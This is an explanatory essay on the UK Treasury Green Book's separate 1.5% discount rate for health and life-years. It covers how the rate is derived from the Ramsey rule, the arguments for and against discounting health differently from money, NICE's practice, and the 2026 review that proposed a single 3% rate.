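# The Green Book's 1.5% discount rate for health, and the discounting of future wellbeing

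## What the 1.5% rate is and how it is calculated

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guidance on appraisal, which means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways of spending public money. Government departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending, and they also use it to assess new regulations. Until October 2026, officials using it marked down most future costs and benefits by a standard rate of 3.5% for each year of delay. They marked down effects on people's health and length of life by a lower rate, the health rate, of 1.5% a year.

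The 1.5% rate came from an older formula, which the Treasury last set out in February 2026. In June 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended cutting the standard rate to 3% and ending the separate rate for health. The Treasury had commissioned the review from the two economists, who work at the universities of York and Exeter. It published its reply on 28 October and reissued the Green Book the same day. The standard rate fell to 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026).

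### Discounting, present value and the QALY

Discounting puts effects from different years on one scale. For each year of a project, an appraiser takes the expected benefits, subtracts the expected costs, and divides the result by a number that grows with the wait:

PV = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, t is the number of years from now, and PV is the present value, or what the future effect is worth today. At 3.5%, £100 of benefit next year has a present value of £96.62. The same benefit is worth £70.89 if it comes in ten years and about £50 if it comes in twenty. Officials can add up the present values for every year and compare the total with that of a rival project.

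Appraisers remove general inflation before they discount, so the rate applies to real goods and services. Freeman and Groom describe a change of rate as a "zero sum game". The government fixes departments' budgets beforehand, so a lower rate does not give it more to spend, and a rate that favours one project must disfavour another. For health, the important effect of a change is which programmes gain priority and which lose it.

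The unit of health in these calculations is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Analysts score a person's health from zero (as bad as being dead) to one (full health) and multiply the score by the number of years spent at that level. Two years at 0.5 make one QALY. A treatment that raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds two QALYs.

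Discounting QALYs is less intuitive than discounting pounds, because nobody can put a year of good health in the bank. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economics consultants from November 2026, one consultant points out that most people can say whether they want £100 now or in five years, but the same question about five QALYs hardly makes sense. People can still choose between whole lives. The consultant compares ten years at 0.8 of full health with five years at full health followed by five at 0.3. The undiscounted totals are 8 and 6.5 QALYs, so someone who prefers the second life gives up some total health to have more of it early.

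### The parts of the standard rate

The Treasury built its 3.5% from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, and added a term for risk:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

Pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight given to a benefit simply because it comes later. The wealth effect, μg, reduces it because future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per head, and μ is how fast the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. The risk term, L, allows for catastrophes and other broad shocks that ordinary appraisals leave out. It also includes a small premium because public projects tend to bring the largest benefits when the country is already doing well.

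The wealth effect is the largest of these components, accounting for two of the 3.5 percentage points, and the one that matters for health. Setting μ at 1 means the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes, so somebody who consumes twice as much gets half as much wellbeing from it. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the average person in 30 years will consume about 1.8 times as much as today, and an extra pound will do about 55% as much good. Discounting at 2% a year applies this reduction to every pound of future benefit.

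All four numbers were judgements, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the February guidance that supplements the Green Book, makes fairly clear how much they could have varied. For δ, the Treasury accepted a plausible range of 0% to 1% and used the midpoint. For μ, it cited published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but kept the 1.0 it had used since 2003. Its 2% for g was the average growth of consumption per head between 1949 and 1999, according to Freeman and Groom, who think it is out of date. Growth from 1996 to 2016 was nearer 1.7%. Setting μ at 1.5 and g at 1.7% would give a wealth effect of 2.55% and a standard rate of just over 4%. The health rate would not change, because it uses neither number.

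Freeman and Groom calculated their recommended 3% differently. They started from a Ramsey calculation with new values, compared the result with government bond yields, survey responses and the practice of other countries, and settled on 2% for risk-free benefits. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of an average public project.

### Taking out the wealth effect

To get the health rate, the Treasury dropped μg and kept the rest:

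δ + L = 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%

HM Treasury argued in the February guidance that an extra pound is worth less to people with higher incomes, but that the wellbeing they get from additional years of life "will not decline as real incomes rise". It therefore left the wealth effect out of the discount rate for health.

The calculation treats a QALY as an amount of wellbeing, and a pound as only a means of getting wellbeing. Economists call wellbeing "utility", so they call this approach utility discounting. Freeman and Groom, who wanted to abolish the separate rate, concede that it is "not strictly incorrect". The calculation also assumes that a healthy year keeps its value as a country grows richer, which the Treasury asserts in its guidance without citing evidence.

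The 1.5% rate is what remained of a general formula after one term was subtracted. It was not an estimate of how people value future health, and it did not come from a survey of patients or taxpayers. The Treasury already wrote the remainder, δ + L, as ρ and called it "time preference". That label is a little misleading, because two-thirds of the 1.5% is the allowance for risk and only a third is impatience. Freeman and Groom refuse to use ρ because they consider its two parts different ideas that need separate treatment.

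The lower rate applied only to effects on health and life. Everything else in the same appraisal, including the cost of producing the health, was discounted at the standard rate. In a screening programme that runs for decades, a nurse's salary in year 30 counted at 36% of its value, while the QALYs the nurse helped to produce that year counted at 64%. On paper, a pound spent on care in year 30 therefore produced about 1.8 times as much health as a pound spent on the same care today.

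The rule also did not extend to NICE, the body that decides which medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service in England, which discounted both costs and QALYs at 3.5%. A member of Parliament asked whether ministers had discussed a move to 1.5% with NICE. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the department replied that they had, several times, and that NICE had reviewed its methods in 2022 and chosen to keep its existing approach.

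### A gain of 100 QALYs in 30 years

Suppose a programme will add 100 QALYs in 30 years' time. At the standard rate, their present value is 100 / 1.035^30, or about 36 QALYs. At the health rate, it is 100 / 1.015^30, or about 64. The gap of 28 QALYs comes entirely from the assumption that people will be richer by then, which is included only in the standard rate.

The programme might compete for funding with a treatment that costs the same, and both would spend the money this year. The treatment yields 50 QALYs immediately. The programme, perhaps a campaign to keep teenagers from starting to smoke, yields 100 QALYs 30 years later. Discounted at 3.5%, those 100 QALYs count as 36, so the treatment has the larger benefit. At 1.5% they count as 64, so prevention has the larger benefit. At the new standard rate of 3% they would count as 41, and the treatment would again come out ahead.

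To be valued the same as an immediate health benefit, prevention that pays off after 30 years must produce 2.8 times as much health at a discount rate of 3.5%, 2.4 times as much at 3% and under 1.6 times as much at 1.5%.

In practice, prevention delivers its benefits over several years. If the 100 QALYs arrive at ten a year from year 21 to year 30, their present value is about 42 at the standard rate and 68 at the health rate, so the ranking still reverses. The choice of rate would rarely change the ranking of a programme that pays off within a few years, because after five years the standard rate leaves 84% of a benefit and the health rate leaves 93%. The health rate mattered for vaccines, smoking, diet, air pollution and anything else where the money is spent a generation before the illness would have occurred.

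### After year 30

Neither rate stayed constant. Both stepped down after year 30 and again after year 75:

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rate | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Health rate | 1.5% | 1.286% | 1.071% |

Each lower rate applied only to the years in its column. For example, an effect in year 40 was discounted at the first rate for thirty years and at the second for the other ten.

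The Treasury's reason for the decline was uncertainty about the future values of the parameters. This uncertainty lowers the long-run rate. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 6%. A benefit of 100 that arrives in a hundred years is then worth either 37 or 0.3 today. The average is about 19, which is what a single rate of 1.7% would give, far below the midpoint of 3.5%. Over long periods the high rate shrinks the benefit to almost nothing, so the low rate supplies nearly all of the average.

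The later health rates, 1.286% and 1.071%, are reduced from 1.5% in the same proportions as the standard rate, which falls to six-sevenths of its initial value and then to five-sevenths. This is slightly odd, because future growth is one of the uncertain parameters behind the standard schedule, and the health rate does not include growth. The Treasury offered no separate argument for the health schedule.

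Small differences in rate become very large ones over these periods. The next table follows 100 QALYs through both schedules:

| Years until the gain | Present value, standard rate | Present value, health rate | Health rate result as a multiple of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 71 | 86 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 36 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 9 | 36 | 3.8 |
| 125 | 3 | 21 | 7.7 |

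The table ends at year 125 because, from 2018, the Treasury limited present value calculations to 125 years, as HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the terms of reference for the 2026 review, explains. A QALY in year 125 counted for about a fifth of a QALY today, and one in year 126 was not counted. The 2018 edition's guidance for effects beyond the limit was to think more broadly about what one generation was taking from or leaving to another. The limit is somewhat less clear in the February 2026 text, as Freeman and Groom noticed. Its main schedules stop at year 125, but its reduced rates, which leave out δ and serve as a check on long projects, run past year 300. These reduced rates cover the standard rate only.

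### How the rule arose

For most of its history the Treasury based its discount rate on the cost of capital, meaning the return the same money could have earned in the private sector, rather than on the Ramsey rule. On that basis it set a rate of 8% for the nationalised industries in 1967 and raised it to 10% in 1969. By the end of the 1980s the rate for public services was 6%, which reduces a benefit 30 years away to about 17% of its value.

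The 2003 edition of the Green Book changed the basis to social time preference, the rate at which society is willing to trade consumption now for consumption later. The standard rate fell to 3.5%, calculated from four parameter values that stayed in place until 2026. The edition also introduced the step-down in the rate for long projects, which according to Freeman and Groom was the first in any government's guidance. The change of basis made the Treasury's later argument about health possible, because the new rate included a separate wealth effect that could be removed, which a rate copied from private returns did not.

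The 2003 edition made no exception for health. The Department of Health used 1.5% for health effects in its own appraisals before the figure became a general rule. The Treasury adopted it in the 2018 edition, after a review by Freeman, Groom and the economist Michael Spackman that left the 3.5% rate unchanged. That edition also introduced the 125-year limit. When the Treasury rewrote and shortened the Green Book in February 2026, it kept the health rate at 1.5%, while the review that would recommend abolishing it was already under way.

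## Does health keep its value as people grow richer?

The Treasury's case for leaving the wealth effect out of the health discount rate depends on three claims: extra money adds less to richer people's wellbeing, a QALY measures health rather than money, and a QALY adds as much to wellbeing when incomes are high as when they are low.

Good evidence supports the claim about money. Freeman and Groom gathered estimates of μ from taxes, savings, insurance and surveys of life satisfaction, and most of those closest to UK policy fall between 1 and 2. If growth left the value of an extra pound unchanged, μ would be zero.

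A QALY is not money, but officials have to convert QALYs into pounds to compare a clinic with a road. Under the old rule they discounted the QALYs first and then multiplied them by what a QALY is worth in pounds today, so they used the 2026 value for a healthy year in 2056. Some members of the expert panels that advised Freeman and Groom were not sure whether the 1.5% applied only to QALYs or also to money values of health. The difference matters because an official who raised the money value of a QALY by 2% a year and then discounted it at 1.5% would make health worth more the longer people had to wait for it.

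Most of the doubt is about whether a QALY's contribution to wellbeing stays constant. An extra year of life probably contributes more as people grow richer, because they can do more in it. If μ is 1, wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption. Suppose people today consume ten times the amount at which life would be barely worth living. After 30 years of growth at 2%, they will consume 18 times that threshold, and a year of life will contain about 26% more wellbeing. That rise of nearly 0.8% a year would lower the right discount rate for life-years from 1.5% to about 0.7%. The starting figure of ten is arbitrary, but any figure above one gives a rise.

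It is less clear whether relief from illness becomes more or less valuable as people grow richer. Richer people can pay for home adaptations and help, and can more easily get work they can do sitting down, so an illness may reduce their wellbeing less. It may also reduce their wellbeing more, because it can keep them from more things they would otherwise enjoy. QALYs measure longer life and better health in the same unit, and a single rule for how their value changes with income is unlikely to be exactly right for both.

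The Treasury also left out growth in health itself, considering only whether rising incomes reduce the value of a QALY. If an extra pound does less for people who already have many, an extra healthy year might do less for people who already live to 95. A full calculation would need a second term for rising health, which would push the health discount rate back up.

### Does the argument cover wellbeing in general?

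A WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one year. The Treasury introduced the unit into appraisal in its 2021 wellbeing guidance so that officials could count effects, such as loneliness, that are neither health nor money.

The case for dropping the wealth effect applies more directly to a WELLBY than to a QALY, because a WELLBY is meant to measure wellbeing itself, so the case doesn't depend on a constant link between health and wellbeing. The 2018 Green Book, as Freeman and Groom quote it, applied its reasoning to all effects measured in "welfare or utility values, such as" QALYs. By that reasoning, WELLBYs should get 1.5% too. A programme that treats depression improves both health and life satisfaction, so if WELLBYs were discounted at 3.5% and QALYs at 1.5%, officials could make its benefits in year 30 look 1.8 times as large by measuring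 them in QALYs.

The weak point is the scale, because people who rate their lives from 0 to 10 have to decide for themselves what a 10 would be, whereas the QALY scale has fixed ends. A richer generation may decide differently, so one point in 2056 could represent more or less wellbeing than one point today. No choice of discount rate would correct for that.

### A lower rate or a rising price

Officials can also get the same result by valuing each future QALY in pounds, letting that value rise over time, and discounting the pounds at the standard rate. Economists call this uprating.

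The money value of a QALY is the wellbeing it brings divided by the wellbeing an extra pound brings. If the wellbeing from a QALY stays constant and the wellbeing from an extra pound shrinks by μg a year, the money value of a QALY rises by μg a year. The Treasury's argument therefore implies that the value of a QALY in pounds will rise by about 2% a year on the Green Book's old numbers.

Take a QALY worth £50,000 today. With uprating at 2%, a QALY gained in 30 years will be worth £90,568, and discounting that at 3.5% gives £32,267. Discounting the original £50,000 at 1.5% gives £31,988. The results differ by less than 1%. In general, uprating at a rate u and discounting at a standard rate r is the same as using an effective rate for health of

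(1 + r) / (1 + u) − 1

With r at 3.5% and u at 2%, this is 1.035/1.02 − 1, or 1.47%. For it to be exactly 1.5%, u would have to be 1.97%.

Uprating the value of a QALY requires an explicit growth rate, which the separate discount rate leaves implicit. The Treasury's argument implies that this growth rate is μg. Economists can also estimate it from how much more people will pay for health as their incomes rise. If a 1% rise in income raises willingness to pay by 1%, the income elasticity is 1, and the value of a QALY should rise as fast as income. The two approaches give the same growth rate only if the elasticity equals μ.

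If the money value of a QALY grew at a different rate from μg, that would be evidence about the Treasury's assumption that the wellbeing from a QALY stays constant as people grow richer. Freeman and Groom recommend new values of 1.25 for μ and 1.5% for g, which make μg 1.875%. If the income elasticity of a QALY's money value were 1, that value would rise by only 1.5% a year. The wellbeing from a QALY would then have to be falling by a little under 0.4% a year, or about 11% over 30 years. This is a better test than any the old rule had, but it is imperfect because many studies compare richer and poorer people at one moment, while uprating depends on what happens as a whole country grows richer.

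Here is what different answers would mean with the standard rate at 3% and growth at 1.5%:

| Yearly rise in the value of a QALY | Assumption | Effective health rate | Present value of 100 QALYs in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | No uprating | 3.0% | 41 |
| 0.75% | Income elasticity of 0.5 | 2.2% | 52 |
| 1.5% | Income elasticity of 1 | 1.5% | 64 |
| 1.875% | Income elasticity equal to μ, at 1.25 | 1.1% | 72 |
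| 2% | The old μg | 1.0% | 75 |

When the standard discount rate was 3.5%, uprating the value of health by 2% a year was equivalent to using the old health rate of 1.5%. Now that the standard rate is 3%, the same uprating gives an effective rate of about 1%, which puts more weight on future health than the old rule did. Uprating by 1.5% a year would now reproduce the old health rate.

### The case for a single rate

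Milton Weinstein and William Stason gave the classic argument for discounting health and money at the same rate in *Foundations of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Health and Medical Practices* (1977). People can save money and spend it on health later. Suppose a QALY costs £10,000 both this year and next. Someone who invests £10,000 at 3.5% can buy 1.035 QALYs next year instead of one now. A QALY next year is therefore equivalent to slightly less than a QALY now, at the same 3.5% rate as money, and an analyst who discounts health at another rate is being inconsistent.

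The argument assumes that £10,000 will still buy a QALY next year. If the price rises by 2%, the investor's £10,350 buys only 1.015 QALYs, and the same reasoning gives a discount rate for health of about 1.5%. The discount rates for money and health therefore have to be consistent with the change in the price of a QALY, but they need not be equal.

Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin raised a different problem in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983). If health is discounted at a lower rate than costs, delaying a programme always improves its cost per QALY, so a government that followed this ratio would never start. Suppose a programme costs £1m and produces 100 QALYs, or £10,000 per QALY, and the government could run it next year instead. Discounting the cost at 3.5% gives £966,184, and discounting the health at 1.5% gives 98.5 QALYs, so the cost per QALY falls to about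 £9,807. After a delay of ten years it is £8,227, and after 30 years £5,569.

Cost per QALY is a poor guide to timing, though, because it leaves out the value of the health gained. If a QALY is worth £30,000, the programme produces £3m of health. A year's delay lowers the present value of that health by about £44,000 but the present value of the cost by only £34,000, so the government should start now. If a QALY is worth £20,000, a year's delay loses about £30,000 of health and still saves £34,000, so waiting is better at first. Each year of waiting makes the health about 2% more valuable relative to the cost, and after seven years further delay would lose more than it saves.

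If officials discount everything at 3.5% but raise the value of a QALY by 2% a year, they get almost the same results as with a separate 1.5% rate for health, including the advantage of waiting. The delay problem is therefore an objection to the idea that health becomes more valuable relative to money, rather than to the separate rate. People who accept raising the value of a QALY each year cannot use this objection against the lower rate.

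Hugh Gravelle and Dave Smith argued in *Discounting for health effects in cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis* (2001) that analysts who value health in pounds each year can discount it at the same rate as other effects, but those who count QALYs need a lower rate for them if the value of health is growing. Werner Brouwer and colleagues also supported a lower rate for health in *Need for differential discounting of costs and health effects in cost effectiveness analyses* (2005), and objected that equal rates put prevention at a disadvantage.

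### What a fixed health budget changes

Those replies treat the cost of a programme as lost consumption, money that taxpayers would otherwise have spent on themselves. But the NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new treatment mostly comes from other patients' care. Karl Claxton and colleagues, including Gravelle and Brouwer, worked out the consequences in *Discounting and decision making in the economic evaluation of health-care technologies* (2011).

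Suppose the NHS can produce a QALY for £25,000. Spending £1m on a treatment therefore deprives other patients of 40 QALYs. If the NHS needs £45,000 to produce a QALY in 30 years, spending £1m then will deprive other patients of only about 22. Future costs count for less because the lost health comes later and because each pound takes less health away. The right discount rate for costs is therefore the rate for health plus the yearly growth in what the NHS pays to produce a QALY.

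On this view, the public's rising valuation of health lowers the discount rates for costs and QALYs together, so it does not justify using two different rates. The rates should differ only if the NHS's cost of producing health is changing. If that cost is flat, costs and QALYs should share one rate, but there is no reason for it to be the standard rate for consumption. Claxton and colleagues thought the assumptions needed to justify using the consumption rate were implausible.

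NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold has risen much more slowly than the Treasury's argument predicts. The threshold is roughly the most NICE will normally accept per QALY for a new medicine. In April 2026 the range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, the first increase in 20 years according to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. The midpoint rose by 20% in cash terms, which is under 1% a year and well below inflation. If the value of a QALY had grown by 2% a year in real terms, it would have risen by nearly 50%. However, the threshold is a policy figure, and it measures neither what the public would pay for health nor what the NHS pays to produce it. Its slow rise is therefore weak evidence against a rising value of health, though it is good evidence that nobody will raise the official value automatically.

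### How NICE discounts health

NICE used to discount costs at 6% and health at 1.5%. In 2004 it moved to 3.5% for both, the change that Brouwer and colleagues protested against. Its committees can make an exception and use 1.5% for both when a treatment is for people who would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and will keep them there for a very long time.

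The exception can be worth a lot of money. If a one-off therapy gives a child one extra QALY a year for 50 years, the gain has a present value of 23.5 QALYs at a 3.5% discount rate and 35 at 1.5%. The lower rate would raise the price that the NHS could justify by almost half, while the recent increase in the upper threshold from £30,000 to £35,000 raises it by 17%.

NICE committees seldom agree to the 1.5% rate. ABPI, the trade body for drug companies, found no appraisal in its sample where a committee had granted it. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* (2026), a conference abstract, found some acceptances, in childhood and early-onset diseases with strong evidence of lasting benefit. Committees turned companies down when the disease had already done irreversible damage, when the long-term evidence was weak, or when the company wanted to discount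 costs and health at different rates, as the Treasury does.

During the methods review that ended in 2022, NICE accepted an evidence-based case for 1.5% as its normal rate. It kept 3.5% because of the wider consequences for policy and public spending, a concern about affordability that does not resolve the theoretical question. The rate stayed the same when the threshold rose in April 2026, and DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* notes that this limits what companies gain from the increase.

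The government has been giving itself a power to direct NICE on its threshold. *Changes to NICE regulations*, the government's response to the consultation on that power, reports that some respondents wanted it to cover the discount rate as well. A health minister told Parliament in November 2025 that NICE is responsible for its own methods (Parallel Parliament, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, 2025), so the Treasury's cut to 3% does not by itself change NICE's rate. One consultant in the York Health Economics Consortium discussion says the basis for NICE's rate is still unclear. NICE has a reason to follow the Treasury down if it borrowed 3.5% from the Green Book, but the Treasury's new figure for consumption is little guide if NICE's rate is supposed to reflect a fixed budget.

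### The 2026 recommendation and the Treasury's reply

Freeman and Groom recommended that officials convert QALYs into pounds in each future year and then discount the pounds at the standard rate. They accepted that health may gain value, but objected to including that gain in the discount rate, which they think should reflect only how long people wait for a benefit and how risky it is. They think anything specific to health should go into the estimate of the benefit, where others can see and debate it.

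The Treasury had already chosen this approach for nature. In 2021 it decided against a special discount rate for environmental effects and said officials should instead raise the prices of ecosystems as they become scarcer. When Freeman and Groom asked about this again in their survey, none of the 11 academic experts who answered wanted a separate environmental rate. Their expert panels broadly favoured a single rate for health too. One survey respondent called the missing income effect in the health rate "a significant error", but this is too strong, because the same effect returns when analysts uprate the value of health.

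The panels stressed that their support for a single rate depended on having a schedule of rising values for health, the environment and other benefits, and they worried that no such schedule exists. Freeman and Groom agree, and say these values must be estimated for their approach to succeed. They suggest raising the value of a QALY by about 2% a year until the Treasury has done this.

How prevention fares depends on that condition. With a 3% rate and uprating at 2%, the anti-smoking campaign in the earlier example counts for 75 QALYs and beats the immediate treatment by more than it did under the old health rate. Without uprating, it loses. A department that adopted the single rate but put off uprating would be assuming that a QALY will be worth no more in pounds to a much richer country than it is today. That assumption is stronger than the one the Treasury made and harder to justify.

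The Treasury announced on 4 September that it would lower the standard rate as part of a plan to encourage investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The University of York reports that the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget statement, along with other changes to discounting, and that the government promised to review the rate every five years. Searches did not find the Treasury's decision on the separate health rate.

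## What remains in the 1.5%: impatience and the risk of catastrophe

Officials can take growth out of the calculation by giving health a lower discount rate or by uprating the value of a QALY. Either way, some discounting remains. Under the old rule it was 1.5%, with 0.5% for pure time preference (δ) and 1% for risk (L). Over 30 years, 100 QALYs would count as 86 with δ alone and 74 with L alone. Only δ gives a QALY less weight simply because it comes later. The usual reason for L is that the QALY may never arrive.

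### The case for a δ of zero

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. Frank Ramsey, whose formula the Treasury later adopted, agreed in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), calling it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones.

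Suppose two people have the same illness, one in 2030 and the other in 2080, and treatment would do each of them the same amount of good. The date doesn't determine who suffers more or has the better claim to help, so favouring the first patient needs another reason. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made this argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They compared distance in time with distance in space, where nobody thinks an injury matters a little less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it.

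Cowen and Parfit accepted some of the usual reasons for discounting, but argued that each should be treated separately. Distant effects are often uncertain, but they do not become less likely by the same percentage every year, and an effect that is certain should keep its full weight. Money can earn interest, but that does not make an illness in 2080 less painful, and the patient gains nothing from the interest unless somebody saves the money for them. Future people may be richer, which is a reason to give less weight to any extra money they receive, but not to their pain. The Green Book already had separate terms for risk and rising incomes, so neither could also justify δ.

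If δ were zero, the discount rate for money would still be positive because of the wealth effect. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommended to the 2026 review that δ be set to zero and the wealth effect kept.

### Arguments for a positive δ

The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond found a mathematical problem with setting δ to zero. If humanity lasts for ever, a society that enjoys one unit of wellbeing a year has an infinite total, and so does a society that enjoys two, so comparing the totals cannot show that the second society is better off. With δ at 0.5%, the totals are about 200 and 400.

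Koopmans showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) that any ranking of endless futures that meets certain consistency conditions must favour earlier wellbeing. Diamond proved in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) that no complete ranking of such futures can rank a future higher whenever a generation gains and none loses, rank it the same when two generations swap levels of wellbeing, and avoid sudden jumps when futures change only slightly.

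These results show that equal treatment leads to logical problems when the future is endless. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that this is not a moral reason to care less about later people. Every Green Book appraisal covers a finite number of years, so its totals are easy to compare. Even in an endless future, a small constant chance of extinction each year would keep the expected total finite.

In a more practical example from Freeman and Groom, an economy has no growth or risk, and a planner with a zero δ is indifferent between a hospital's benefits today and the same benefits in 1,000 years. That seems odd, although a real government that preferred the hospital today would have other reasons, such as doubt about whether anyone would build the later one. A δ of 0.5% also has an odd result, because it makes one hospital today worth about as much as two in 140 years. Freeman and Groom do not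 think either example decides the matter.

In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), Kenneth Arrow objected that setting δ to zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. In a simple model where savings always earn the same return, the best plan with δ at zero is for each generation to save 1/μ of its income. That is 80% if μ is 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend, and 100% if μ is 1, the Treasury's old value. Arrow quoted Rabbi Hillel, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?", and thought a generation could reasonably give some priority to itself.

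However, a δ of 0.5% does little to solve this problem. If savings earn 3%, it cuts the required saving rate only from 80% to 67%, and lowering it to 20% would take a δ of 2.25%. The high saving rate also depends heavily on assuming that returns never fall. If each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before, as economists usually assume, the best long-run saving rate is no higher than capital's share of national income, or roughly a third, even with δ at zero.

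Cowen and Parfit replied that a limit on sacrifice should be stated as a limit, because a discount rate also reduces the weight of future harm when avoiding it would cost people today almost nothing. In any case, Green Book appraisals mostly help officials choose between projects within budgets that ministers have already fixed, and do not set the national saving rate. Freeman and Groom think a small δ might still be a safeguard, though admittedly an imperfect one, if the government has no reliable way to consider fairness between generations separately.

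Another defence is that people may justifiably favour those close to them. If parents may put their own children before strangers, perhaps a generation may put its children's generation before remote descendants. Andreas Mogensen examined this idea in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). He answered some of Parfit's objections to it but found other limitations, which largely disappear when the whole world makes the decision, as with climate change. The Green Book guides a single national government, so these limitations are hard to avoid in its case.

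A constant yearly rate is also a poor way to represent partiality. With δ at 0.5%, the health of someone who is 20 today counts for 14% less when they reach 50, although they are the same person. The weight also keeps falling at the same rate between people born 300 and 400 years from now, although all of them are strangers to anyone alive today.

A government might instead use a positive δ to respect its citizens' impatience, but the evidence on their preferences gives little support to 0.5% in particular. Experiments on small private rewards find yearly rates of around 30%, which nobody proposes to use for public projects. Freeman and Groom report that surveys asking people to choose between public benefits for different generations often find about 1% or less, though a 2026 survey found about 4%. The people with most to lose from discounting have also not been born, so they cannot express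 a preference.

Interest rates are no better a guide to public preferences. Economists sometimes estimate δ by subtracting the wealth effect from the return on safe investments. Inflation-linked UK government bonds yield about 2%, so a wealth effect of 1.875% gives a δ of about 0.1%. Freeman and Groom think the fear of economic disasters lowers safe returns by half a percentage point, and adding that back raises δ to about 0.6%. With the higher wealth effect of 2.55% calculated earlier, δ would be negative.

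Impatience is a better reason to discount when it concerns a person's own life, because patients who prefer relief now to slightly more health later bear the loss themselves. But it is unclear whether people are impatient about health. In the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, one consultant says people generally want good experiences sooner, while a colleague thinks many would accept slightly worse health today to be healthier later in life.

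The Green Book used the same δ for benefits to people alive today and benefits to people not yet born. Most of the benefits of an anti-smoking campaign for teenagers go to people who are already alive, some of whom might accept a small discount on their own later health. Cleaner air in 80 years will mostly benefit people who do not exist yet, so discounting their health would rest on other people's impatience.

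### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Frikk Nesje asked more than 200 researchers who had published on discounting to give a value for each part of the discount rate. The mean answer for δ was 1.1% and the median was 0.5%, but the most common answer was zero, and 38% of answers were between 0% and 0.1%.

The same team later surveyed philosophers for *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). The philosophers' median was zero, but their mean was 0.9%, so some must have given much higher values. When the philosophers chose δ and μ together for a climate model, the median pair was 0.075% and 1.25.

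For the 2026 review, Freeman and Groom ran a smaller survey. It reached people through several routes:

| Group | Answers on δ | Median δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK academics | 22 | 0.50% |
| People reached through social media | 17 | 0.25% |
| Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis | 12 | 0.35% |
| Academic experts | 9 | 0.10% |
| Government | 8 | 0.50% |
| Everyone | 68 | 0.50% |

Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5% because it was the median in this survey and in the 2018 one, and because it was already the Green Book's value. They also thought it was low enough to limit discrimination against future people while still allowing officials to rank projects.

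These reasons are less independent than they look. One respondent defended 0.5% because it was the median in the 2018 survey, and others may have started from the Treasury's existing figure. The median without the government respondents was 0.45%, and the small expert group chose a much lower value. A median can also be a value that no expert supports. For example, it would be 0.5% if half of the experts thought δ should be zero and the other half thought it should be 1%.

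A survey can show that 0.5% is a respectable choice and that experts disagree, but not whether someone's health should count for less because it comes later. That depends on the arguments, which favour a δ of zero for people not yet born and give at most weak support to a small positive δ within one person's life.

Uncertainty about the right answer also favours a lower δ over long periods. Freeman and Groom cite a 2020 result by the economist Antony Millner about planners who disagree on δ but accept that they may change their minds. If zero remains one of the possible views, the value they should use for the distant future tends towards zero. A simple average shows why. If δ is equally likely to be 0% or 1%, the average weight on wellbeing in 100 years is the same as under a single rate of 0.38%. Over 500 years, the equivalent rate is 0.14%. This would give the Treasury a reason, independent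 of economic growth, to lower the health rate over time.

### The test with δ at zero

The February 2026 guidance required a second calculation for appraisals that ran beyond 50 years. Officials first used the normal rates, then repeated the calculation without pure time preference (δ), which lowered the starting rate from 3.5% to 3.0%. HM Treasury based this requirement on the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a decision irreversibly moved significant wealth from future people to present ones.

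The test could make a large difference. A £100 benefit in year 100 had a present value of £5.08 at the normal rates and £7.74 without δ. Officials had to explain the gap, which the guidance treated as an estimate of the wealth transfer caused by pure time preference. There was no equivalent test for health. Such a test would have used a health rate starting at 1%, and 100 QALYs in year 30 would have counted as 74 instead of 64.

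Freeman and Groom advised the Treasury to drop the test. They argued that a present value should be the government's single best estimate of social welfare, and that officials should show the undiscounted costs and benefits over time so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. For effects beyond 125 years, they wanted a fuller analysis of welfare. An undiscounted timeline would be useful, especially for health, because it shows how many QALYs arrive in each period. But it would not show how much a project's ranking depends on δ, as the second calculation did.

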